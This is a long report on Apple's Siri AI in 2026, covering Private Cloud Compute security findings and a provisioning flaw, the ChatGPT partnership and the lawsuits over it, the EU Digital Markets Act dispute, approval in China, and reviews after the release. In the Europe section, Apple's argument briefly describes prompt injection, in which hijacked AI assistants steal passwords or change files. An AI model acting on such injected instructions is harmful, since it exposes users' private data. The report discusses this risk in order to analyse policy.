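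The findings are still a reason for caution about the transparency claims, because in two cases the working system did not do what Apple's documentation or code indicated, and the team discovered this only by experimenting. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

The team also found that users could not tell when a request went to PCC and had no setting to keep everything on the device. Even summarizing an email used the servers. The team measured the server model between December 2025 and early March 2026, before Siri AI and the move to Google, so the study supports Apple's basic design but provides no evidence about the Google servers.

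A more serious flaw became public on July 31, 2026. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), by the security company Sentry, describes a bug in the program that prepares a PCC server when it starts. This program has full control of the machine and runs before the usual protections are active. It did not properly check where it saved downloaded files, so an attacker who controlled the server's configuration could place files where they did not belong. The researcher used this to redirect the server's operating data to his own machine. *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) identifies him as Drinor Selmanaj, Sentry's founder.

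Operating data would not normally include the text of requests, because Apple allows only approved fields to leave a server. An attacker would also have needed control over the configuration, which an ordinary user doesn't have. But PCC is supposed to withstand insiders who might have that control. Wondrasek (2026) argues in *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple’s OS 27*, a software company's blog post, that attestation confirmed which software was on the server but did not cover some of the configuration files. If so, a phone could have accepted a server running approved software with a malicious configuration. Wondrasek adds that Apple has fixed the bug and that there is no sign anyone used it against real users.

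Selmanaj found the flaw with the virtual research environment that Apple gives to researchers. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced it in October 2024, along with the security guide and rewards for reporting flaws. It runs on a Mac with an Apple chip. Researchers can use it to start a copy of the server software, send it requests and check the public log, according to SecurityWeek. The bug is evidence that PCC had a serious weakness and that outsiders can find such weaknesses, at least in the version for Apple's chips.

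### What the auditors checked

EY's report is narrower, covering only provisioning, the process by which Apple checks a new server and issues the certificate that lets phones trust it. Each server must pass five checks, and several people must take part so that no single employee can approve a doctored machine. EY concluded on June 25, 2026, that Apple's controls had been effective from May 1, 2025 to April 30, 2026.

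EY's report is useful evidence because outside researchers can study software on a Mac but cannot watch Apple install a server. EY did not examine security at the three outside data center companies, and it expressed no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services. The report describes only servers with Apple chips, and the period it covers ended more than a month before Apple announced the move to Google.

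Apple publishes these reports quarterly, each covering the previous 12 months, and had released four by July 2026. The next was due to cover the period to the end of July, which includes the first weeks of PCC at Google. Users would learn something about those servers from it only if Apple also asked the auditors to examine them.

### The promised guide and research access

In June, Apple promised researchers studying the Google servers an updated security guide, public research tools, and access to live servers in a special research mode. Live access is important because a Mac cannot reproduce the servers' Intel and Nvidia hardware. Apple said the guide update and details of the research program would come "later this year".

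Apple expanded the guide on July 7 with new chapters on agents, image generation and speech. None of the chapter titles mentions Google Cloud, Nvidia, TDX or Titan, so this does not look like the promised update. ConductAtlas recorded only a minor change in August. In mid-July, the newest entry on Apple's list of security research posts was still the June 8 announcement, and InfoQ wrote that month that the guide and the research documentation were still to come.

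Wondrasek wrote in late August that Apple's rewards for finding flaws already extended to PCC on Google Cloud. Even if they did, rewards are of limited use to researchers who can't access the servers. There is no confirmation that Apple had published the Google chapters or opened live servers to researchers by early December 2026, with less than four weeks left to keep its promise.

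## Rival chatbots on the iPhone, and the absence of Siri AI in Europe and China

Private Cloud Compute protects only the requests that Apple's own models handle. Questions that people ask ChatGPT through Siri go to OpenAI. Other companies' assistants have much less access to an iPhone than Siri AI does. Apple and the European Commission disagree about how and when Apple must share that access, so iPhone owners in the European Union do not have Siri AI.

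### ChatGPT's slow start in Siri

Apple added ChatGPT to Siri in December 2024. When Siri could not answer a question, it asked the user for permission to send the question to ChatGPT, along with any relevant photo or document, and then showed the reply. Users did not need an OpenAI account. Apple hid the IP addresses of people without one, and OpenAI agreed not to store their requests. OpenAI's usual data policies applied to people who connected an account. ChatGPT could also generate text in Writing Tools and answer questions about what was in the camera's view.

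OpenAI had hoped that its association with Apple would bring it prestige and that Apple Intelligence users would buy ChatGPT subscriptions. It described its disappointment in court filings that became public on September 23, 2026. A month after the launch, OpenAI thought ChatGPT in Siri had started slowly and lowered its forecast of weekly users, according to 凤凰网's *关系是这样破裂的？* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report. By the summer of 2025, it considered the results far below expectations. OpenAI also described the feature as "persistently underperforming," according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT in Siri 'Persistently Underperforming,' Says OpenAI* (2026).

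One explanation for the weak demand for ChatGPT in Siri is that turning it on took several steps. Another is that Siri used ChatGPT only in certain situations and handled other requests itself, as InternetUA's *OpenAI визнала слабкий попит на ChatGPT в інтеграції із Siri* (2026) points out. OpenAI also blamed weak demand for Apple's own features, in words quoted in TechRadar's headline, *‘Apple Intelligence saw minimal usage’*. Anyone who liked ChatGPT could also already install its free app, which did more than the version in Siri.

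According to Homola (2026), in *Propadák jako alibi?*, it is hard to tell how bad the results were because the key figures in the public filings are redacted. OpenAI also had a reason to make the results sound bad, since it was defending against a claim that its deal with Apple had given it an unfair advantage. But if OpenAI did lower its forecast in January 2025, it was already disappointed seven months before anyone sued.

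### The lawsuits over the partnership

Elon Musk's X Corp and his AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and is now called SpaceXAI, sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas in August 2025. They accused Apple and OpenAI of conspiring to monopolize the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026).

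OpenAI responded that the contract was not exclusive. It had asked Apple for two years of exclusivity and Apple had refused, InternetUA reported. Apple's refusal is a good defense against the claim that the contract shut out Grok, though the request also shows that OpenAI wanted rivals shut out. OpenAI added that its market share was falling at the time, as Google, Anthropic, Meta and Grok itself gained users.

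Musk's companies announced on September 14, 2026, the day Apple released iOS 27, that they had resolved their claims against Apple (Claims Journal, *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple*, 2026). Their case against OpenAI continues (Katz, *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*, 2026). OpenAI demanded to see the settlement because its terms might undermine the remaining allegations. The judge ordered the parties to give him a copy to read in private (Law360, *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*). The court then ruled that the settlement was not relevant to the case against OpenAI and that OpenAI could not see it (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*). It is therefore not publicly known whether Apple promised Grok a place in Siri.

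OpenAI had also considered suing Apple over the ChatGPT deal, according to AppleInsider's *ChatGPT as an extension in Siri dramatically underperformed, says OpenAI* (2026), but there is no confirmation that it did. Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Apple sues OpenAI over 'pervasive' theft of trade secrets* that Apple filed a 41-page complaint on July 10, 2026, accusing OpenAI of using stolen trade secrets to "jumpstart its hardware efforts". That suit is about devices and does not directly affect ChatGPT's place in Siri, so Apple is still offering its customers a chatbot from a company it accuses of theft.

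OpenAI's executives had worried that Apple would move quickly to find another AI partner. Apple did, and it gave Google a much larger role than OpenAI ever had.

### Extensions

Craig Federighi said in 2024 that Apple wanted to let people choose other chatbots, and mentioned Gemini as a possibility. In March 2026, Mark Gurman reported that Apple was preparing Extensions, a system for this in iOS 27. Text in an internal version of the Settings app described Extensions as a way to connect "agents" in a user's other apps to Siri and to more of the system. The App Store would have a section for them, which Gurman called "a marketplace of sorts", as quoted in MacRumors' *iOS 27 Rumored to Feature All-New Siri App With 'Extensions' Feature*. In May, he reported that Apple had tested connections to Claude and Gemini.

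This would differ from the ChatGPT arrangement, which Apple negotiated with a single company and built into its software. With Extensions, a chatbot's maker could presumably add support to its own app, and anyone who had installed the app could then choose it in Siri. The word "agents" suggests that these chatbots might do more than answer questions, but the Settings text did not specify which data an agent would receive or whether it could act in other apps.

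Apple did not mention such a menu at WWDC, and the test version of iOS 27 offered only one outside chatbot. The Siri app uses Siri AI unless the user holds down the text field and taps "Ask…", which opens a menu with two choices, Siri and ChatGPT (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*). Bloomberg was right that people could pick an outside chatbot in Siri, but there is no confirmation that Apple had added Claude, Gemini or Grok by the September release.

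Users can choose ChatGPT in the Siri app, but it does not have all of Siri AI's abilities. Its replies come from OpenAI's servers, and it cannot search the user's messages for context.

### What a rival cannot do on an iPhone

Bruegel, an economics think tank in Brussels, lists four things an AI assistant needs from a phone's operating system: a gesture that starts it, the content on the screen, actions inside apps, and models that run on the device. It compiled the list for Android, but the same categories show where Siri AI has an advantage on the iPhone. The table adds personal data, which is central to Apple's product.

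| Access | Siri AI | ChatGPT through Siri | A rival's own app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting it | "Hey Siri", the side button or a swipe from the top of the screen | Through Siri | The app's icon, a widget or, on newer models, the Action button |
| Personal data | An index of messages, emails, photos and other content | The request and any files the user agrees to send | What the user types or uploads; photos, contacts and calendars with permission |
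| The screen | Visible text, plus items that developers have labeled | Images the user agrees to send | Screenshots the user shares |
| Actions in other apps | Actions that fit Apple's schemas, across many apps | None known | A few that iOS offers to every app, such as adding a calendar event |
| On-device models | Apple's models, built into the system | None; it runs on OpenAI's servers | Apple's general on-device model, or the app's own within iOS memory limits |

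Suppose someone wants to text her brother the flight details that an airline emailed her. Siri AI can find the email, write the message and, if she agrees, send it. With a rival's app, she would have to find the email and copy the details herself, unless she had connected the app to an online account, such as Gmail, that let it find the email. The app could draft the message and perhaps open it in Messages, but she would have to press Send. iOS gives no outside app a way to search her text messages.

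These limits are partly a security feature. iOS has always kept apps apart so that a malicious or badly written app cannot read another's data. Apple made an exception for its own product, Siri AI. The question in Brussels is whether other companies should get the same exception.

Apple has already given up one of these advantages in Japan, where a law similar to the EU's took full effect in December 2025. iPhone users there can set the side button to open another company's voice assistant. This is the easiest kind of access for Apple to share because it gives the other company no information about the user.

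### Apple's case against opening these functions in Europe

On the day it presented Siri AI, Apple announced that people in the EU would not get it with iOS 27 or iPadOS 27. In the announcement, *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms, known as gatekeepers, to open certain functions to competitors. Siri AI is also unavailable on the Apple Watch in the EU, because the watch needs a nearby iPhone that has it.

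Mac and Vision Pro owners in the EU get Siri AI because the gatekeeper rules do not apply to those devices' operating systems, as *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) explained. Someone in Paris can therefore ask Siri AI on a Mac to compare three price quotes but cannot continue the conversation on an iPhone. Developers in the EU also cannot test their apps with Siri AI on iPhones and iPads, so some European apps may work poorly with it when it arrives.

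Apple argues that the Commission's reading of the law would force it to give any virtual assistant direct access to private data, and control over other apps, as soon as Siri AI launched. It says an assistant could then read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act in any app on its own, without the user watching. Apple also notes that security researchers have hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos and to change files and account settings.

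Apple proposed software called Trusted System Agent, which would sit between an outside assistant and the rest of the phone. Rivals would use this software to get the same features as Siri AI. Apple wanted to release Siri AI first and introduce the software gradually over 18 months. According to Apple, the Commission rejected this and every other proposal the company made.

The danger Apple describes is real, because prompt injection threatens any assistant that reads emails from strangers and can send messages. An outside assistant adds another risk, because it would probably send the user's data to its maker's servers, which may lack protections like those of Private Cloud Compute.

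But Siri AI is vulnerable to the same attack. Apple's case is weaker still because Mac users can already let an outside program read their files and control other apps, and Tim Cook told investors in April that people were buying Macs to run AI agents. Apple could reply that phones hold more intimate data and that iPhone owners expect stricter protection. That would justify requiring more safeguards on the iPhone, but it is a weaker reason to let Siri AI go without competition for 18 months.

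### The Commission's answer

The Commission denied that the law had kept Siri AI out. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told reporters on June 9 that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only". He said Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption instead of offering a solution that complied with the law (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). Granting it would have denied other AI agents an equal chance with iPhone users during that time. Regnier compared the Commission to a police officer, who would not exempt a driver from the speed limit.

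He also said Apple had been "simply unable" to develop a way of sharing access that met the EU's privacy and security standards, as quoted in The Star's *No tech rule exemption for Apple, EU regulators say* (2026). In a written statement reproduced by Gruber, Regnier described only "a few contacts" with Apple about Siri AI, while Apple described several months of proposals.

The rule at issue is Article 6(7) of the DMA. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* explains that gatekeepers must let other companies use the same hardware and software features of the operating system that their own services use. Access must be free of charge. The article does not ban new products, and AI built into a designated platform is already covered. A company that breaks the law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeated infringements. For Apple, 10% would be more than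 $40 billion.

Apple's phrase "nearly unlimited access" is somewhat misleading, because Article 6(7) requires Apple to give rivals access equal to what it gives Siri AI. Apple is obliged to share the ability to search messages and act in other apps because it chose to give its own assistant those abilities. The article also allows a gatekeeper to take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of the system, as long as it can justify them.

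The two sides therefore agree on more than their statements suggest. Apple accepts that rivals should eventually get the same abilities as Siri AI, and the Commission accepts that they need to meet privacy and security standards. They disagree about whether Siri AI can launch before rivals have access, and probably about how much control Apple's intermediary would have over them. Regnier publicly objected to Siri AI launching first but did not reject the idea of an intermediary, so the Commission might have answered differently if the Trusted System Agent had been finished.

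It is unclear how much of the agent existed. According to Gruber, an unnamed Commission official told the Financial Times that the Commission "lacked a concrete proposal" explaining how the agent would work. Gruber found Apple more credible because its executives had described a detailed proposal on the record. That is a reason to doubt the official, but Apple has not published the design, which would settle the matter. The 18-month schedule also suggests that much of the work was still to come. If so, the Commission would have had to let Siri AI gain users with only Apple's promise that the work would be finished.

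### The competition argument

Eighteen months could matter a great deal in this market. Bruegel argues that most people carry only one phone, so whoever controls its operating system also controls which AI services can compete. AI services improve as people use them, so if one gets an early lead because it came with the phone, others may find it hard to catch up, as happened with search engines.

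The argument is strongest for abilities that only the phone's maker can grant. Regnier also pointed out that Google powers Siri AI, which is another reason for concern. Google makes Android, the other main phone system, and supplies its AI assistant. If Siri AI were the only capable assistant on the iPhone, Google's technology would have a privileged place on nearly every smartphone in Europe, though Apple's models are not the same as Google's Gemini chatbot.

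The counterargument is that ChatGPT became one of the world's most popular apps without any of this access. According to OpenAI's filings, ChatGPT gained little from being built into Siri, which suggests that integration with the phone matters less than regulators think. But this is weak evidence about the value of full access, because users needed several steps to reach ChatGPT through Siri, and it had no access to their personal data.

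### The Android decision and what it means for Apple

The Commission has already applied Article 6(7) to AI assistants on Android, publishing draft measures in April 2026 for how Google should give other assistants the access that Gemini has. Apple was not the target but submitted a long response accusing the Commission of several legal errors, including extending access to uses that the gatekeeper did not pursue with its own services. Apple also objected that the measures treated the same software both as a feature to be shared and as a service entitled to access such features. Apple presumably expected the Commission to apply the same reasoning to the iPhone.

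The Commission issued its final decision in July. It kept 12 of the 13 features in the draft but classed five as restricted, according to an analysis in Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026). An assistant needs certification before it can use those five, and Google runs the certification. According to the analysis, this is a marked move toward flexibility that gives Google some of the discretion the draft had ruled out.

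When Apple complained in June that it would have to open the iPhone without essential protections, the only published template for AI assistants was the stricter draft. The Commission's July decision lets a gatekeeper check assistants before they get the most sensitive access. That decision does not bind Apple, but it makes it harder to claim that the DMA leaves no room for safeguards.

It did not persuade everyone that a deal was near. Gruber could not imagine Apple ever accepting such a system on the iPhone. He doubted that Trusted System Agent would allow everything the Commission was demanding on Android, such as letting outside assistants run in the background without restriction. If he is right, Apple and the Commission disagree about more than the 18 months, because Apple's idea of equal access would be narrower than the Commission's.

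Google released Gemini on Android phones in the EU and then received an order to share its access. Apple instead held Siri AI back, which leaves its customers there without the product but avoids an order or a fine over it.

### The state of the European dispute in December 2026

*EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Cook spoke by video on June 30 with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice president responsible for technology. In a statement carried by Euronext, the Commission described the talk as "a constructive exchange" and said work was continuing. It announced no agreement, and iOS 27 came out in September without Siri AI in the EU.

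*Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reports that in early October Gurman considered a further delay of about five months the best case, which would mean March 2027 at the earliest. He saw the delay as a way for Apple to put pressure on the Commission. This is plausible, because Apple named the law in its headline and expressed disappointment on behalf of its European users. But the threat of a very large fine would also be enough to explain the delay.

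Apple also has something to lose, since Europe accounted for nearly 27% of its sales in its last fiscal year, according to The Star. Apple's European figures include countries outside the EU, however. As of early December 2026, no agreement, release date or formal decision on Siri AI has been confirmed.

### China

In China, companies must register generative AI services with the internet regulator before offering them to the public. The regulator checks the services' security and whether their answers comply with Chinese rules on content. By 2025 it had approved hundreds of Chinese models but none of the leading American chatbots. Apple therefore needed a Chinese partner even for the Apple Intelligence features that customers elsewhere had been using since 2024.

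Apple Intelligence received its first regulatory approval in China in July 2026. *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026) named Baidu and Alibaba as Apple's reported partners. The regulator cleared Alibaba's models for use in Apple Intelligence in mid-October, shortly before the iPhone Duo launched, according to *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* (Tate, 2026). The July approval was probably only part of what Apple needed. Cook, by then Apple's executive chairman, confirmed during a visit to Shanghai that Apple Intelligence had approval for China, according to China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026).

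At the time of the October clearance, Apple had not yet released Apple Intelligence in mainland China, and there is no confirmation that it had done so by early December. Apple had said in June that Siri AI would not be available in China on any device, including the Macs that have it in Europe.

Even with Alibaba's models approved, Siri AI still faces obstacles in China. Apple built it on models made with Google, and the most capable one runs in Google's data centers. Google has no data centers in mainland China. Apple would have to get its own models approved and find somewhere else to run the most capable one, or rebuild much of the assistant around Alibaba's models. It would also have to decide where to process the personal messages and emails that Siri AI sends to a server. A state-owned company has operated iCloud for mainland users since 2018, and Apple has not explained whether its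 privacy promises for Private Cloud Compute would apply unchanged in mainland China.

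## Release in September 2026 and how well Siri AI works

Apple released Siri AI to the public in English on September 14, 2026. It was not available in China, or on iPhones and iPads in the EU. Most reviewers said it could now find things in a person's own messages, emails and photos and take simple actions in apps, as Apple had promised in 2024. They were less impressed by its answers to difficult questions, and unlike some rivals, it had no mode for working through a long task alone. Nearly all of this evidence comes from individual journalists and bloggers who chose their own questions.

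### From the test versions to the release

Developers could install Siri AI from June 8, although some first spent up to a few days on a waiting list. One early tester struggled to get it to read data from other companies' apps. On July 7, *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* (Lovejoy, 2026) reported that this had started to work in the third developer version. The only known examples were electric car apps, which let Siri AI report how much battery a car had left. Two people had got this to work, but Lovejoy's colleague Fernando Silva could not with his own car. Apple opened testing to the public about a week later.

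At its product event on September 9, Apple confirmed that Siri AI would arrive with iOS 27 on September 14. It had not previously said whether the assistant would come with the update or later in the year. Apple also announced daily usage limits and said it would later charge people who wanted to exceed them.

On release day, much of what was new about Siri AI in other companies' apps was not yet available. In its release announcement, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)*, Apple wrote that Siri AI "already works seamlessly" with other developers' apps. Its examples were texting a friend in WhatsApp and playing a book on Audible, which it said users could "continue" to do. Apple said newer abilities would come "soon", including drafting an email in Microsoft Outlook, finding a homework assignment in Notability and adding a restaurant to the travel app Tripsy.

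People who declined the beta could turn Siri off or use the older version, which Apple now called Siri Classic, according to Andrew Cunningham's review for Ars Technica. They could not turn off Apple Intelligence as a whole.

Some people who wanted Siri AI had to wait for it. On September 18, a TechRadar reviewer wrote that they had "finally" received it. Chawake (2026) reported in *iPhone users no longer have to wait in line for Siri AI* that Apple dropped the mandatory waiting list in early November, so owners of eligible iPhones could get the assistant immediately. The most likely reason for the list is that Apple wanted to control how fast the load on its servers grew.

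Apple added more languages on October 26. Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish* had listed the five planned for that month. German and Italian, which Apple Intelligence already supported, were not on the list. Apple had less reason to add those two quickly, since most of their speakers live in the EU, where iPhones do not have Siri AI.

HomePod owners had to wait longer for Siri AI. The September HomePod update contained the system behind it but did not turn it on for existing HomePods, according to a MacRumors report that Tsai quotes. The system is named Linwood in the software, which was Apple's 2025 code name for the version built with its own AI models. The name may mean that the released product descends from that version, even though Apple ended up making the models with Google.

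Siri AI still appears to be labeled a beta. Apple's newsroom headlines from the release to mid-November cover the new languages and several new devices, but none is about the end of the beta.

### Daily limits and the price of more

In June, Apple had mentioned daily limits on some features but didn't make clear whether conversations with Siri would count. Tim Cook was equally vague on July 30, on his last earnings call as chief executive. MacRumors' *2TB iCloud+ Plan to Feature Another Key Benefit With iOS 27* (2026) quoted him as mentioning "some kind of upgrade possibilities" through iCloud+, Apple's paid storage plans.

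Apple's September support document listed Siri AI first among the features with usage limits. Users who reached a limit would have to pay or wait for a "time out period" to end. MacRumors' *Apple's Fine Print* (2026) pointed out that Apple had not said how much it would charge or how.

Apple supplied some of the missing details on November 16 in a new version of the document, which Hackett (2026) reproduced in *Limits Coming to Apple Intelligence and Siri AI for Those Without iCloud+*. The larger storage plans raise the limit, and there is no separate Siri subscription. The table combines Apple's multiples with the US prices on Apple's *iCloud+* page. The last column covers Shortcuts, an app in which people build their own automations.

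| Plan | Price per month | Daily limit for Siri AI | Cloud Pro model in Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Standard | No |
| 50 GB | $0.99 | Standard | No |
| 200 GB | $2.99 | Up to 2 times the standard | Yes |
| 2 TB | $9.99 | Up to 5 times | Up to 5 times the access |
| 6 TB | $29.99 | Up to 10 times | Up to 10 times the access |
| 12 TB | $59.99 | Up to 20 times | Up to 20 times the access |

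Apple has not published the standard limit, so these are multiples of an unknown number, though it calls the free allowance "generous". The allowance may change from day to day, because Apple says it can depend on the type of feature, the complexity of a request and how busy the system is. Each device has its own limit for each feature, so someone with an iPhone and a Mac presumably gets two free allowances for Siri AI.

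When users reach the limit, Siri AI stops handling "advanced requests" until the allowance resets. Everyday tasks such as timers and calendar events keep working and never count toward the limit. Apple has not precisely defined which requests are advanced. For example, asking what time a flight leaves seems like an everyday task, but Siri may need a server model to find the answer in an email.

Apple says the limits are meant to keep the service reliable for everyone, but cost is probably another reason. Setting a timer costs Apple almost nothing, while every request to a server model uses expensive hardware, some of it in Google's data centers. One MacRumors reader predicted that Apple would make the free version "just annoying enough" to sell upgrades. That is possible, but nobody outside Apple can check it before the limits take effect.

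The daily limits on Siri AI take effect with iOS 27.3. Apple was testing them in the update's second beta on November 16, according to Gizchina's *Siri AI Gets a Daily Limit in iOS 27.3 Beta* (2026), and MacRumors had reported in October that the finished update would arrive in December. In some countries, paying for iCloud+ will not raise the limit. AppleInsider's *iCloud+ subscribers get higher Siri AI limits, but not everywhere* (2026) found no explanation from Apple for this.

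### Tests with a stated method

In June, Cult of Mac repeated the three biggest demonstrations from Apple's keynote with the reviewer's own questions and data. Nearly all of them worked as well as they had on stage. Apple had prepared for these tasks, so the results provide little evidence of how well Siri AI handles others. The test was still useful for checking that the demonstrations were real, because in 2024 Apple had reportedly shown something closer to a concept video.

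The blogger Nick Heer tested Siri AI with requests from an early Siri demonstration, which he had also tried in 2018. One was "I'd like a romantic place for Italian food near my office." According to Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive*, the older Siri always had trouble with "near my office", at least for him, but the first test version of Siri AI handled it flawlessly.

Techlicious' *Is the new Siri really better?* compared the old and new versions on everyday tasks for a couple of weeks. The reviewer asked Siri AI to turn on a 7:30 alarm, then asked which other alarms were set for around that time. Siri AI listed alarms for 7:33 and 7:36, and turned them on when the reviewer asked it to turn on "those" as well. The old Siri often wouldn't have understood what "those" meant. Techlicious called the new version a clear step up but found a couple of the headline features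 disappointing.

The journalist David Pogue ran a much larger test in the week of the release. He gave the finished version 125 requests, from looking up his driver's license number to listing what other people were waiting for him to do. *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026) summarizes the results. If the "100+" in the headline counts successes, Siri AI got more than 80% right.

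That is higher than the two-thirds to 80% that an Apple executive reportedly gave for the abandoned version in early 2025, but the figures are not really comparable because Apple and Pogue tested different requests and may have counted successes differently. Pogue had also used the test version all summer, with growing enthusiasm, so he knew better than most people how to phrase a request.

Jason Snell agreed with Pogue's overall verdict. In Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026), he called the assistant "quite good" if not perfect. He thought the failures showed where Apple should work next, above all on connecting Siri to more apps. He named Apple's own Health app as one of them, so both Apple and outside developers have work left to do.

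### A restaurant found and a vending machine behind a locked door

Pogue then published *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (2026), a log of requests from one busy day, which is closer to normal use. Of the 14 requests up to dinner on the second evening, 12 worked. Pogue chose the day to show what Siri AI could do, so it is not a random sample.

| Kind of request | Requests | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Finding something in his own emails, photos and other data | 7 | 1 |
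| Facts, places and directions | 4 | 1 |
| Actions, such as sending a photo | 3 | 0 |

Fourteen requests are too few to measure reliability. Even if they were a random sample, the result would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 60% to 96%. The individual cases are more informative than the overall success rate.

On a trip to Austin, Pogue wanted to return to a barbecue place from an earlier visit but couldn't remember its name, so he asked Siri. Siri answered that, based on his photos from the city, the place was Terry Black's BBQ. He later found the photo himself.

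To answer, Siri AI had to work out that the question was about an earlier visit, find the photos from it, pick out one connected with barbecue and get a name from it. The name could have come from a sign in the photo or from its location data, but it's unclear from Pogue's account which. Pogue didn't need to remember that the answer was in his photos or when he had taken them.

The same afternoon, Pogue was hungry between two talks and asked Siri, "Where's the closest food of any kind?" Siri named a Farmer's Fridge about 450 feet away and showed a map. He ran there in 98-degree heat and found that it was a vending machine inside a locked federal building. He then ran to the hotel, apparently to eat.

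The machine may well have been the nearest food, but Siri AI apparently lacked, or did not use, the information that the public couldn't get in. A person who knew the building would have skipped it. Pogue couldn't tell that the answer was wrong until he went there, because it was worded as confidently as the correct ones. This mistake only sent him on a short run, but the same kind of mistake about a pharmacy at night would matter more.

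Pogue's other failed request was for a photo of himself with Tim Cook. He had one, but Siri could not find it because he had never labeled Cook as a named person in his photo library. When he asked for pictures of himself at Apple Park, Apple's headquarters, Siri found them at once. How well personal context works therefore depends partly on how well people have organized their data, and a user who gets "I couldn't find any" should probably try again with a place or a date before believing it.

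### How reviewers judged it over weeks of use

Longer reviews during the test period were mostly favorable. Ryan Christoffel of 9to5Mac published *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for* (Christoffel, 2026) after using the test version for more than a month. He called himself a "casual" AI user who mostly uses it in place of web search, and guessed that this made him typical of iPhone owners. His needs may be typical, although he himself is not, since he writes about Apple for a living.

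Gizmodo's *Apple F*cking Did It* (2026) reached a similar verdict after just over a month of daily use on an iPhone Air. *The New Siri AI*, a blog review from the summer, found Siri good enough to replace other chatbots for everyday questions, partly because calling it up is quicker than opening the ChatGPT app. It also reported bugs and found the dictation a bit behind. In September, Pogue also had to correct a dictated "except" to "accept", though he could do it by voice.

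The iPhone Air has the newer dictation and voices, as does the iPhone 17 Pro, which Velasco (2026) used for *I spent a week with Siri AI*. Owners of an iPhone 15 Pro or 16 could find dictation and voices worse than these reviews suggest, although requests that go to a server should work much the same.

### Compared with ChatGPT and other agents

Federico Viticci's review for MacStories, which Tsai quotes at length, is more mixed and has the most useful comparison of Siri AI with its rivals. Viticci considers Siri AI's models "subpar". He thinks it is ideal for quick facts, such as an actor's age or the meaning of a word, because its answers are fast and short. For anything harder, he still prefers ChatGPT, which can reason for longer and combine that reasoning with web searches. He also compares the Siri app to the chatbot apps of two years earlier.

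Pogue, by contrast, wrote that Siri AI can replace ChatGPT or Claude for most of what people ask them. The two reviewers probably disagree more about what people ask an assistant than about Siri itself. Someone who wants opening hours and film trivia will agree with Pogue. Viticci runs his own AI agents and writes about automation, so he reaches an assistant's limits sooner than most people.

The choice of model may partly explain his disappointment. According to Cunningham, Siri by default mainly uses AFM 3 Cloud, not the more capable Cloud Pro. If ordinary questions rarely reach Cloud Pro, a reviewer could fairly find Siri's answers weak after seeing little of Apple's strongest model. Apple's published evaluations compare its models only with one another, so they don't show how either model compares with those of other companies.

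Viticci's other complaint was the lack of an agent mode, in which the user describes a goal and the software works toward it through many steps, for minutes or hours, checking results and adjusting its plan. ChatGPT had offered one since July 2025, with its own browser for tasks such as researching a purchase and filling in the order. Siri AI carries out only short sequences of actions while the user waits, so Viticci could not give up Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work, or Hermes Agent, which he had set up himself.

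Yet he came to like Siri AI because, unlike either of those, it can act inside the native apps on an iPhone or iPad, which iOS prevents outside agents from doing. He wrote that its actions are simpler and its results not always perfect, but that he had found nothing else like it for people who prefer such apps to websites. He wondered whether the assistant was good in itself or only had an unfair advantage. Although the distinction hardly matters to users, it matters a good deal to regulators in Brussels, because an independent reviewer has said that Siri AI's appeal rests on access that Apple denies to others.

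Cunningham found the new Siri so similar to Microsoft's Copilot and the AI answers in Google Search that it "barely seems worth remarking upon". He meant this partly as praise, because Apple had finally caught up. Unlike Viticci, he liked how plain the Siri app was, because he had lost count of the different Copilot apps Microsoft had shipped.

### Speed, storage and working offline

In *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, Heer (2026) called the released version really capable but complained mainly about its speed. He said it took several seconds to pause audio, which he thought should be instant, and he remembered the older Siri as at least a little faster.

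A plausible cause is that Siri AI first has a language model interpret the request, which is useful for a question about an email but unnecessary for a one-word command. If so, Apple could fix it by processing the simplest commands in fewer steps. Heer did not test this, and nobody seems to have published timings.

Siri AI also failed at most requests when Cunningham disconnected a Mac from the internet. If iPhones behave the same way, a traveler on a plane without Wi-Fi might not be able to ask Siri for a hotel membership number, even if it is stored on the phone.

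This has annoyed some Mac owners because Apple's on-device models take up a lot of space. Howard Oakley, who writes about the inner workings of macOS, put the extra storage at as little as 10 GB but more often about 30 GB. Thirty gigabytes is nearly an eighth of the 256 GB in Apple's cheapest Macs. Besides Siri, the models handle other jobs, including dictation and writing help. But people who turned down Siri AI couldn't turn off Apple Intelligence as a whole to remove the models.

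### Use since the release

No confirmed figure shows how many people use Siri AI or how often. Building a feature into the iPhone does not guarantee that people will use it, since ChatGPT in Siri fell far short of OpenAI's forecasts.

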